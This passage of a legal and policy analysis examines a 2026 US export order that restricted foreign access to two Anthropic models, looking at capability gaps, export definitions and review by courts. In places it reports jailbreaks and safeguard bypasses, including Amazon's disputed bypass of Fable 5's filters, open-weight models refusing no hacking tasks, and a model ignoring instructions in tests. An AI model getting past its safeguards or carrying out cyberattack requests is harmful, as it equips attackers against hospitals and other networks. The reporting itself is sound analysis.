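This calculation leaves out what defenders do during the gap, which AISI calls a "preparation time" for them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the Project Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. If defenders fix the worst flaws in those months, the benefit remains after the adversary catches up. But this is evidence for a staged release, in which defenders have the model and attackers don't, whereas the June order took the model away from both.

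Finding flaws doesn't help much if the fixes arrive slowly. Firefox browser developers publish the code of a fix before they ship the update, and an attacker can study that code to work out the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A hospital that takes three months to install updates would gain little from a five-month head start.

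The estimate also assumes a one-time restriction. If the government restricted every new frontier model, the adversary would stay about six months behind for as long as the gap lasted. This could matter because attackers and defenders compete, and the newest models can do things that older ones can't. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed on Zero Energy, the network that the two Astra models solved every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Martin, expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. Until then, denying an adversary the best model could keep it out of reasonably secure networks and limit it to badly run ones.

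The gap may depend on access. If Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distilling American models, cutting them off would put them further behind, and 198 days would be an underestimate. A short suspension could also matter more than 9% suggests. Fable 5 launched 37 days before the release of Kimi K3, and the suspension took up about half of that time. If Kratsios is right about Moonshot, the order may have deprived the company of a good part of its data, although that was not its purpose.

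Other omissions make a restriction look more effective than it is. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A Chinese intelligence service could plausibly get a Chinese company's model before the public does, and Moonshot was already offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October. The calculation also assumes that nobody evades the restriction, which is unrealistic because users can lie about who and where they are.

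### Whether equivalent models were already public

Critics of the June order objected more simply that adversaries did not need to wait, because equivalent models were already available. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In late June, Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that open-weight models had closed the gap. He took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to mean that governments could no longer keep these abilities from malicious users.

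Uren was a few months early. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, averaged 11 of 32 steps on The Last Ones. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is closer, but Epoch AI notes that some of the early benchmark results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that both models were near the maximum score on many tests. On newer and harder tests, the released version was much better at writing exploits.

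Safeguards are another reason why similar scores can mislead. Testers usually switch them off to measure the most an American model can do, but a hacker with a GPT-5.5 account has to get past them. The same is true of Fable 5, which is why the disputed jailbreak mattered. Safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to get past. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. The researchers work for a competitor, but AISI had a similar result with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of its tasks.

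Reliability matters more on a real network than on a simulated one, because each failed attack can alert the defenders. In the simulation The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. If attempts are independent, a hacker using Kimi K3 needs ten attempts for a 65% chance of at least one success. With a model that succeeds six times in ten, two attempts give an 84% chance. GLM-5.3 had a similar weakness in October. It completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

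The argument that access lets adversaries attack more targets at once is weaker, because open-weight models are cheap to run. In AISI's July comparison, tasks that cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Someone with downloaded weights does still have to find the computing power, whereas a customer of an American provider can use that company's data centres.

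These replies were reasonable in June, but by November they were much weaker for models at the level of Mythos 5, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched it in AISI's tests and came without effective safeguards. An American order to an American developer can't change that. The voluntary review scheme that the White House agreed with leading developers in August also appears to leave out open-weight models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*), although Chinese open-weight releases worry Washington most.

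## Whether giving access to a model counts as an export

If letting a foreign customer query Fable 5 is not an export, a re-export or a transfer, Anthropic needed no licence to keep serving its customers, and Lutnick's letter restricted little more than Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick applied laws about transferring technology to the "mere usage" of a model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

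Suppose a bank analyst in Copenhagen types a question into Fable 5, which runs on a server in Virginia. Only the model's answer leaves the United States. To call this an export, a lawyer has to argue either that the answer is itself subject to BIS controls or that using a model amounts to receiving it.

### The definitions

Section 734.13 of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export first as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The separate definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code "but not object code". Source code is the text that a programmer writes, and object code is the version that the computer runs. A company can therefore give a Chinese student in Boston a copy of a controlled program in object code without making a deemed export, but emailing the same file to someone in Beijing is an export.

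Under section 734.15, an inspection counts as a release only if it "reveals" the technology. When BIS rewrote these definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release and that "potential access" isn't one, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay on the June order. A laboratory releases nothing to a foreign visitor who walks past a cabinet of controlled blueprints without reading them.

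Mayer Brown notes that ECRA defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) added a note clarifying that information outside its definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. BIS therefore has no authority over most of what Fable 5 writes, such as a translated contract.

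### Weights

Sending a copy of the weights abroad is the easiest case to classify. If Anthropic sent one to the bank in Copenhagen, it would be transmitting an item out of the United States, which is an export under the first definition. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to the Harvard essay, access to them is probably a release of technology.

The best opposing argument applies only inside the United States. Model weights resemble object code at least as much as source code, because people mostly can't interpret them. If weights count as object code, Anthropic could give them to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco without making a deemed export.

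BIS took the opposite view in the AI Diffusion Rule, where it listed weights under entry 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. The Harvard essay treats this entry as gone by June 2026, but it was still in the regulations that August, although BIS wasn't enforcing it. Lutnick didn't rely on the entry, and weights remained subject to the EAR after BIS deleted it in November. This is because BIS keeps jurisdiction over American items that aren't on its control list, which it labels EAR99, and can still require a licence for particular users or uses.

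Lutnick's letter, though, named the models themselves, not their weights. Mayer Brown says that if the model is the controlled item, the letter would be the first time Commerce has treated a model as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before modern chatbots.

Anthropic could also argue that it had published the models. Under section 734.7, technology or software falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and the Harvard essay calls this a "plausible out" for the company. The argument is weak because the public could use Fable 5 but couldn't copy it or pass it on, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. BIS does count some subscriptions as publication, but a Fable 5 subscription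 doesn't give subscribers the weights the way a journal subscription gives them the articles.

The exclusion works much better for open-weight models. When BIS revised it in 2016, one commenter called publication by internet posting a "loophole" and another warned of intentional abuse, but BIS still confirmed that posting online counts as publication. BIS can write exceptions, though, and it still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that let a computer-controlled machine tool make a gun.

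All of this assumes that the servers are in the United States. If a provider runs its model in a Frankfurt data centre to serve European customers, it has sent the weights to Germany. Under section 734.18, sending encrypted technology abroad or storing it there doesn't count as an export, provided the encryption is end-to-end and the company doesn't deliberately store the technology in a D:5 country such as China. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the exclusion appears to cover only sending, taking and storing. So BIS may have power over the copy in Frankfurt even if it has none over the analyst's use of a server in Virginia.

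### Remote access and the cloud opinions

BIS has addressed the remote use of computers in three advisory opinions to companies that asked whether they needed licences.

In the first, BIS (2009) considered providers that rented out computing power to customers who supplied their own data. The provider couldn't see what customers ran. BIS concluded that this was a service outside the EAR, because the provider didn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. For the same reason, the provider didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. It would be exporting if it sent customers controlled software, or unpublished manuals on how to use the system. If a customer sent its results abroad, the provider would not normally be the exporter. Responsibility for compliance therefore fell mostly on the customer, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explained.

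The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with cloud companies whose foreign IT administrators can see customers' controlled technology. BIS concluded that such a company was not making deemed exports to those administrators, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011). This wouldn't help Anthropic with its own foreign engineers, who work with Anthropic's technology rather than a customer's. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the logic of the first opinion "a bit at odds" with normal export rules, and found "no clear victor" after the second.

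BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses the situation closest to that of a hosted AI model. The company that requested it wanted to let customers use full-featured applications in the cloud without downloading them. BIS found "no export of software", because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. It added that foreign government users could use certain restricted encryption software this way without a licence. DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the explanation of how software companies could serve customers abroad without triggering export requirements.

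By this reasoning, Anthropic doesn't export software to the analyst in Copenhagen, who also sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. Mayer Brown describes the three opinions as BIS's consistent approach and notes that they are still on its website. Companies have relied on them for years. BSA, a software industry group, cited them in 2023 when BIS was considering restrictions on remote access to AI chips. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Rozenshtein is slightly more cautious, saying only that it is "far from clear" that remote use is an export.

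But the opinions give Anthropic only limited protection. In the 2009 opinion, the customer brought the data and the provider supplied only computing power. Anthropic supplies the model, which contributes most of what is valuable in an answer. BIS also warned in that opinion that different facts might lead to different obligations, and in 2014 it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". The regulations also provide that nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR. Read literally, this doesn't stop Anthropic from citing one to show that something *isn't* subject to the EAR, but it gives little reason to think BIS considers itself bound by its opinions.

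The wording of the regulations gives Anthropic a better argument. In section 734.17, BIS defines export more broadly for encryption software, to include making it "available for transfer" outside the United States over a network. BIS evidently could have written a similar rule for other software, but it wrote this one only for encryption. Even that rule is about people who can obtain a copy of the software.

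Commerce could instead cite section 734.19, which covers passwords and similar access information. A company that would need permission to transfer controlled software also needs permission to share a password if it knows that the recipient will obtain the software as a result. This would plainly apply if an Anthropic employee gave a foreign intelligence officer the password to the server that stores the weights. It is hard to see how it would apply to a customer's password, which only lets her ask the model questions.

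### Answers as technology

Commerce has a stronger argument if it focuses on the model's answers, because those do leave the country. Suppose the user in Copenhagen is a hacker who asks Fable 5 how to break into a hospital's network and gets a usable reply. Section 734.15 counts a written exchange of technology as a release, and a conversation with a model is a written exchange. If the reply is technology, sending it to Copenhagen is an ordinary export, and giving it to a foreign person in San Francisco is a deemed export.

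Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology "arguably" covers such replies. He reasons that the EAR apply to equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and that some of the model's outputs may be information necessary to develop or use such equipment or software. This argument avoids the problem with the cloud opinions because it doesn't depend on whether the user received any software.

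The word "necessary" is an obstacle, because a reply can be useful to a hacker who could have managed without it. Mayer Brown says that the EAR use "required" where the statute has "necessary", while Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both quote "necessary" from the regulations. With either word, Commerce would have to name an item that the information is needed to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter didn't name one. Some replies would also fall under the exclusion for published material. If Fable 5 merely describes a flaw already in a public catalogue, as some of the flaws in Amazon's test were, it is hard to call that description controlled technology.

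Code is a little different, because software is itself an item. When Fable 5 writes a spreadsheet macro for the Danish bank, it may well be sending an item of American origin to Denmark. Even if that counts as an export, BIS requires no licence for most ordinary software sent there. To restrict dangerous code, Commerce would still need a licence requirement that covers it, and the one in the letter applied to the models rather than the code they write.

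Rozenshtein assumed on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, that the government was trying to control particular categories of dangerous output. The Harvard essay, written with the letter available, rejects that reading because Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name and mentioned no category of output. Mayer Brown also had the details of the letter but leaves open the narrower interpretation that BIS was concerned with the models' offensive outputs and wasn't claiming power over AI models generally. The Harvard reading fits the letter's wording better, though Mayer Brown's fits the reasons officials gave in public, which were all about hacking.

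Even if some answers are technology, Commerce can't necessarily stop people from asking questions. The Harvard essay argues that because an answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, a ban on access is at most a control on potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein's point that a blanket ban depends on whether the filters work supports a similar conclusion. It would make the order's legality depend partly on the disputed facts about Amazon's bypass. If the filters work, the theory supports requiring a licence for attack code but not restricting the Danish bank.

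### Distillation and the object-code comparison

Commerce could also argue that access gradually gives the model away through distillation. It might say that handing over blueprints a page at a time is as much a release as handing over the whole set at once. Anthropic would have difficulty dismissing this argument, because it has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

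The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will make this argument and answers it by comparing a hosted model to object code. An engineer can work backwards from a program's object code to something like its source code, although this is slow and difficult. BIS nevertheless leaves object code out of the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because the model could be distilled.

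The comparison favors the government too much in one respect. Someone with object code has the entire program and can spend years reverse-engineering it, whereas a Fable 5 customer receives only the model's answers and loses even those if Anthropic closes the account.

But the comparison helps only some of Anthropic's customers. BIS excludes object code from deemed exports, which happen inside the United States, but sending object code to Copenhagen is still an export. The comparison is therefore much stronger for a Chinese student who uses Fable 5 in Boston than for the analyst in Denmark. In her case, Anthropic has to rely on the simpler point that it sent no copy of the model anywhere.

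The comparison would also be less persuasive if distillation were much easier than reverse engineering. A regulator can reasonably ignore a method of copying that is rarely worth the effort, but it would have more reason to worry about one that gives a competitor most of a frontier model's abilities in a few weeks. How much Chinese laboratories have gained from distillation is still disputed.

Under the regulations, whether access counts as an export depends on whether it reveals technology. A distilled model behaves like the original but has different weights, and the laboratory that trained it has never seen the original's weights. To treat distillation as an export, the Commerce Department would have to define the technology as the model's abilities rather than its weights or code. That would be a large change, because anyone who uses a product long enough can learn something about its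 abilities.

Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the slow-release theory could justify an order against accounts that send that many, or perhaps a limit on how many questions any foreign customer may ask. It can't easily justify cutting off a customer who asks only a couple of questions a week.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would settle much of this. The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate "remote access" as well as exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under American jurisdiction from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

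BIS could then require licences for remote access and penalise companies that provided it without a licence. The definition covers even negligent access, but the bill doesn't lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for a crime. Before issuing regulations, Commerce would have to tell the relevant congressional committees what risk it was addressing, how the rules would address it and how they might affect the economy. It wouldn't need the committees' approval.

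This definition would probably cover both the analyst in Copenhagen and a Chinese student in Boston using the server in Virginia, since neither is where the item is. Anthropic might still argue that its customers have access only to answers and not to the item that produces them. The bill's text isn't limited to chips, though the members who spoke for it were mostly thinking of Chinese companies renting them. In the version the House passed, the definition covers any foreign person, but one cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, according to the Congressional Record (2026).

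The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access. The House would have had little reason to vote to grant that power if BIS already had it. Mayer Brown adds that Lutnick, in his letter, seems to assume BIS already has the authority that the bill would create.

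This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously than Lawler that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. The bill has passed only the House and is not law, and what House members believed in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it wrote ECRA in 2018.

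BIS already has some power over remote services. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that its "catch-all" controls, which depend on who will use something and for what, could apply to some cloud services. BIS made a similar point in the 2009 opinion that put cloud computing outside the EAR. An American who knows that a service will directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work needs a licence to provide it, even if there is no export. The regulations now put similar limits on Americans' support for certain military-intelligence uses and users. So BIS could probably have forbidden Anthropic to knowingly serve a Chinese military intelligence unit without deciding whether access is an export. This power wouldn't have let Lutnick cut off a Danish bank, but it fits the danger he described much more closely.

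In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips, without waiting for the bill, by regulating shipments of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The shipment is the export, and the remote use is only the reason it needs a licence. This is consistent with the view that remote use is not itself an export. BIS can't easily do the same for Fable 5 on a server in Virginia, because nothing is being shipped abroad that it could require a licence for.

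BIS could instead try to rewrite its definition of a release. By their own terms, the regulations describe only how far BIS has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. According to the Harvard essay, Congress has apparently accepted BIS's power to adopt the deemed-export rule by leaving it alone for years. BIS might ask a court to accept a definition covering remote access on similar grounds. But Congress has had no remote-access rule to leave alone, and BIS has told companies since 2009 that remote access is not covered.

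According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill passed the House by 369 votes to 22 and went to the Senate Banking Committee. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, still showed it there in August. In mid-November, after BIS announced its chip rule, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported only that the bill had passed the House.

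### Emergency powers

Other laws can apply whether or not access counts as an export. The main one is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions and dealings in property that involve foreign interests after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses it to run sanctions. According to the Harvard essay, OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. BIS warned in 2009 that cloud companies might need a licence from OFAC to serve some destinations, even though they didn't need one from BIS. The clearest examples of American law restricting remote services come from IEEPA rather than the export-control statute.

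Commerce can't apply OFAC's interpretation to the EAR. Those regulations are based on ECRA, so a broad reading of "transaction" under IEEPA doesn't change what "release" means in them. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the letter that BIS used to impose a licence requirement on one company.

IEEPA, unlike ECRA, also has an exception for "informational materials". The Berman Amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to restrict them, which protects the exchange of things like books and films with people in sanctioned countries. According to the Harvard essay, Fable 5 and its outputs are arguably informational materials. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, makes this argument in its complaint. It claims that the order exceeds both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick didn't cite IEEPA in the letter, however.

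Whether the argument works may depend on when the information is created. Fable 5's answers are usually text or code, which looks like informational material. But the Harvard essay describes the exception in OFAC's sanctions rules as one for *preexisting* materials, and Fable 5 writes its answer only after the customer asks. A court might think this is closer to hiring a consultant than to buying a book. The timing would then help the government, even though it weakens the government's case under the EAR, where an answer that doesn't exist yet is at most potential access to technology.

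The Harvard essay also doubts that Executive Order 13873 can support a restriction on what American companies provide to foreigners. In the order, issued under IEEPA in 2019, President Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology, which seems relevant to a model that finds software flaws. But the order was meant to keep risky foreign technology out of the United States. Under the order, agencies must also determine which countries or people are foreign adversaries, and the government would struggle to justify that label for a country like Denmark, though it could readily apply it to China or Russia.

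## How Commerce can act by letter, and who can review it

Even if using Fable 5 from abroad is an export, BIS needs a licence requirement that covers it, and there wasn't one until Lutnick created it by letter on 12 June. He cited two powers, one concerning military intelligence in about ten countries and the other concerning emerging technologies. Neither easily supports a worldwide order, but ECRA makes it difficult for anyone to challenge the order in court on that ground.

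### From the finding to the withdrawal

ECRA requires Commerce to set up ways of telling people that they need an export licence, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation or order (U.S. Code, 2021). Before the June letter was public, Just Security linked this power to weapons of mass destruction. ECRA has a separate notice provision for those weapons, but the general provision isn't limited to them.

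Lutnick's letter relied on section 744.22 of the EAR, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under that section, BIS must first find an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to certain foreign military-intelligence bodies or uses. The text does not require BIS to publish the finding or show the company its evidence.

BIS then notifies the company by letter, or notifies everyone through the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A letter imposes the licence requirement immediately. To apply for a licence, Anthropic had to use BIS's online portal and mention the letter in its application, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Under section 744.22, an applicant must also supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence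 use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. Congress has said BIS should generally decide within 30 days, which is longer than the suspension of Fable 5 lasted.

A company that wilfully ignores the letter risks a fine of up to $1 million under ECRA, and individuals risk up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose a civil fine for each violation of $300,000 (since raised for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS treated every foreign customer as a separate violation, a thousand of them could cost Anthropic $300 million. BIS must give the company notice and the chance of a hearing before imposing a civil penalty, but the company has no right to a hearing about the letter itself.

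The requirement has no expiry date and lasts until BIS sends another letter revising or rescinding it. In June, Lutnick first revised it for trusted partners using Mythos 5 and then withdrew it. Both times he changed the requirement itself instead of granting Anthropic a licence under it.

These letters are usually much narrower than Anthropic's. In 2025, BIS sent letters to the chip designer Nvidia about exporting some of its products to China, according to *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. A company that gets such a letter knows which products it can't send to which country, and can keep selling in most of the world. Anthropic's letter meant it couldn't offer either model in any foreign market without a licence.

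### The military-intelligence power

Section 744.22 concerns the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of foreign armed forces. BIS names several of them, including Russia's GRU, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The section also covers Iran, Belarus and Venezuela, among other countries. An exporter that knows an item is going to one of these organisations already needs a licence. The letter provision lets BIS require one when the exporter doesn't know this but BIS thinks the risk is too high.

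Denmark isn't one of the listed countries, so to require a licence for a bank in Copenhagen, BIS has to argue that the bank's access could end up with, say, the GRU. The regulation covers "diversion" as well as direct use, and it covers the listed bodies wherever they are located. Because intelligence services use front companies and Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its customers apart by nationality, the government can argue that every foreign account carries some risk.

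That argument would also justify restricting Americans' access, since the GRU could open an account under a stolen American name, yet the order left Americans free to use the models. BIS would also have to explain why it found an unacceptable risk in access by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test the models' safeguards. The regulation allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", which is an odd description of every export of two models to every country.

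Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give BIS's finding a factual basis in the public record, but says it is unprecedented to use such a finding to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the choice of section odd and notes that Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

That omission matters because BIS defines a "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining weapons and other listed military items in support of one of these bodies. Using Fable 5 to translate intercepted messages wouldn't obviously count. BIS could instead rely on who the user is, since the regulation separately covers items intended for a listed body. But criminal hackers and commercial laboratories that want to distil the model aren't military-intelligence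 bodies, and BIS covers civilian spy agencies in a different section. The regulation therefore fits the danger that Lutnick named in his letter much better than it fits the jailbreak that officials discussed in public.

The licensing terms were also poorly suited to a worldwide order. Read literally, they applied the same presumption of denial to an application to serve a British hospital as to one to serve Russian military intelligence. Anthropic would also have had to describe the hospital's military-intelligence use, even though there was none. BIS might well have applied the terms more sensibly, but the section was evidently written for customers BIS wants to refuse.

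### The emerging-technology power

Lutnick's second power is in a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817. It isn't limited to a list of hostile countries, so it is the better basis for a worldwide requirement. Commerce first used it in the June letter, according to an export-control expert cited in a Reuters report in Dawn.

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out two steps. First, the president leads a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security" of the country. They must consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in America, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must "include a notice and comment period" so the public can respond.

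The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that describes the first step. The Secretary can impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress approved of letters for this purpose. The dispute is over whether Commerce can send a letter about a technology that hasn't been through the first step.

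The natural reading of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is that the power to set controls covers only technology that the agencies have identified. The law firm Akin Gump read it this way long before the dispute over Anthropic. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), which the firm published a month after ECRA passed, says the law effectively requires an interagency, "regular order" process for identifying these technologies and adding controls on them.

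Commerce could reply that an interim power is useless in an emergency if the department has to wait for public comments before using it. It could also point out that Congress required the process to include a comment period but didn't say that one must come before every letter. BIS did ask for comments in November 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. But asking about a whole field of computing is much less specific than identifying two models, or the particular ability that makes them dangerous. And "interim" still has a meaning under the stricter reading, because Commerce could use a letter to cover the months between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation on it.

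At the House hearing in July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global reports. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS doesn't "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" before sending a letter.

This is a good answer for section 744.22, whose text has no interagency step, but not for section 4817. Under section 4817, the agencies' job is to identify the technology beforehand, not to approve the letter, and Kessler didn't point to any occasion on which they had done so. Other parts of the government were involved in the calls with Amodei before the order, but a day of urgent phone calls among senior officials is hardly the "regular, ongoing" process that Congress described.

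Section 744.22 might therefore support a requirement aimed at users in China and Russia, and perhaps at suspicious accounts elsewhere. To restrict a Danish bank with no sign of a connection to such users, Commerce needs section 4817, but it seems to have skipped the first step under that section.

Section 4817 also has an exception that could have helped Anthropic. Congress wrote the exceptions in IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, into ECRA twice, first as a general limit on the act and again in section 4817, which says the Secretary "may not control" technology they cover. One of them protects "informational materials," though the Harvard Law Review essay treats that protection as a limit that IEEPA has and the export regulations lack. An opponent of the order can therefore make the informational-materials argument even though Lutnick didn't rely on IEEPA. The argument is still uncertain,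 because the protection leaves out some exports that the government already controls for national-security reasons, and because Fable 5 writes its answers only on request.

### What courts can still hear

People who want to overturn a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The act requires agencies to consult the public before issuing most rules, and it lets a judge strike down a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency has to defend its decision by showing the judge the evidence it had at the time.

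Congress exempted almost everything BIS does under ECRA from these parts of the APA, apart from some penalty proceedings, so a judge can't set aside a BIS letter under the APA just because its reasoning was poor. If Anthropic had sued, it might never have got a ruling on whether Amazon's bypass was serious enough to justify the order, the question it cared about most.

Because of the exemption, the APA doesn't require BIS to consult the public on its published rules either, which is how BIS could bring its chip rule into force in November before taking comments. This undermines Rozenshtein's explanation that BIS sends letters to avoid the delay of public consultation. Letters do avoid a requirement under ECRA that the president notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and explain why, because a letter to one company isn't an amendment.

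The exemption doesn't remove the comment period in section 4817, because that requirement comes from ECRA itself. But the requirement is hard to enforce, because without the APA, a company's main remaining arguments are that Commerce acted *ultra vires* (beyond the powers Congress gave it) or violated the Constitution.

Both arguments came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which involved a different statute with its own limits on lawsuits. An analysis in Lawfare argues that such limits don't bar lawsuits over actions the statute never authorised. It adds that constitutional claims can survive even broad limits, citing *Webster v. Doe* (1988), where the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims although he couldn't challenge the dismissal under the APA. The same reasoning probably applies to ECRA, because Congress exempted actions under it from the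 APA but didn't bar every lawsuit.

An *ultra vires* claim is hard to win, though. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency has acted entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Skipping the comment period may not meet that test, because a judge could call it a mistake in using a power that Commerce does have. The informational-materials argument fits the test better because "may not control" is a specific prohibition, but a court would still have to decide whether it covers Fable 5.

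Anthropic has already won on constitutional claims once. In *Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order* (2026), a federal court held that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company in violation of the First Amendment and denied it due process under the Fifth Amendment. The court also found the supply-chain designation arbitrary and capricious, a kind of finding that ECRA's exemption rules out. It did not grant Anthropic summary judgment on its *ultra vires* claim about the separation of powers.

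Anthropic couldn't simply have repeated those arguments against Commerce. A retaliation claim needs evidence that officials were punishing the company for what it had said, and nobody has produced direct evidence of that for the June order. The Fifth Amendment claim looks more promising, since by its own account Anthropic had 90 minutes and few details. But the government can act first and hold a hearing later if the danger is urgent enough, so a court would have had to decide how urgent this was, and might have looked at the evidence about the bypass to do so.

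### Encryption code as speech

The best-known constitutional challenge to export controls is about encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department, which then treated encryption as a munition, told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

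A district judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts almost never allow prior restraints. During the case, the government moved most encryption controls to Commerce, so the later rulings were about the EAR. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with the judge, two to one, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered applicants no review in court.

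One could say much the same about a licence requirement that lasts "until further notice" and has no criteria for ending it. But the panel's decision isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Commerce relaxed its rules on encryption source code in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export controls were lawful.

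Hoefer writes that the policy debates after these lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code. That matches government practice since then, but the courts never finally decided when a licensing requirement for code violates the First Amendment. The *Bernstein* panel also limited its decision to source code that people use to express ideas to each other, and said it wasn't holding that all software is expressive. Model weights would be a harder case for First Amendment protection because people mostly can't read them.

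Anthropic's position in June was also weaker than Bernstein's because he wanted to publish his work, while Anthropic kept its model secret and sold access to it. A court might see the order as a restriction on a commercial service that happens to produce text. American customers could claim a right to receive the model's answers, but it isn't settled whether those answers are anybody's speech. The closest modern equivalent to Bernstein would be an American researcher whom BIS told not to publish a model's weights. If the government tried to restrict open-weight models by licence, it would probably face a challenge like Bernstein's.

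### The Legion lawsuit

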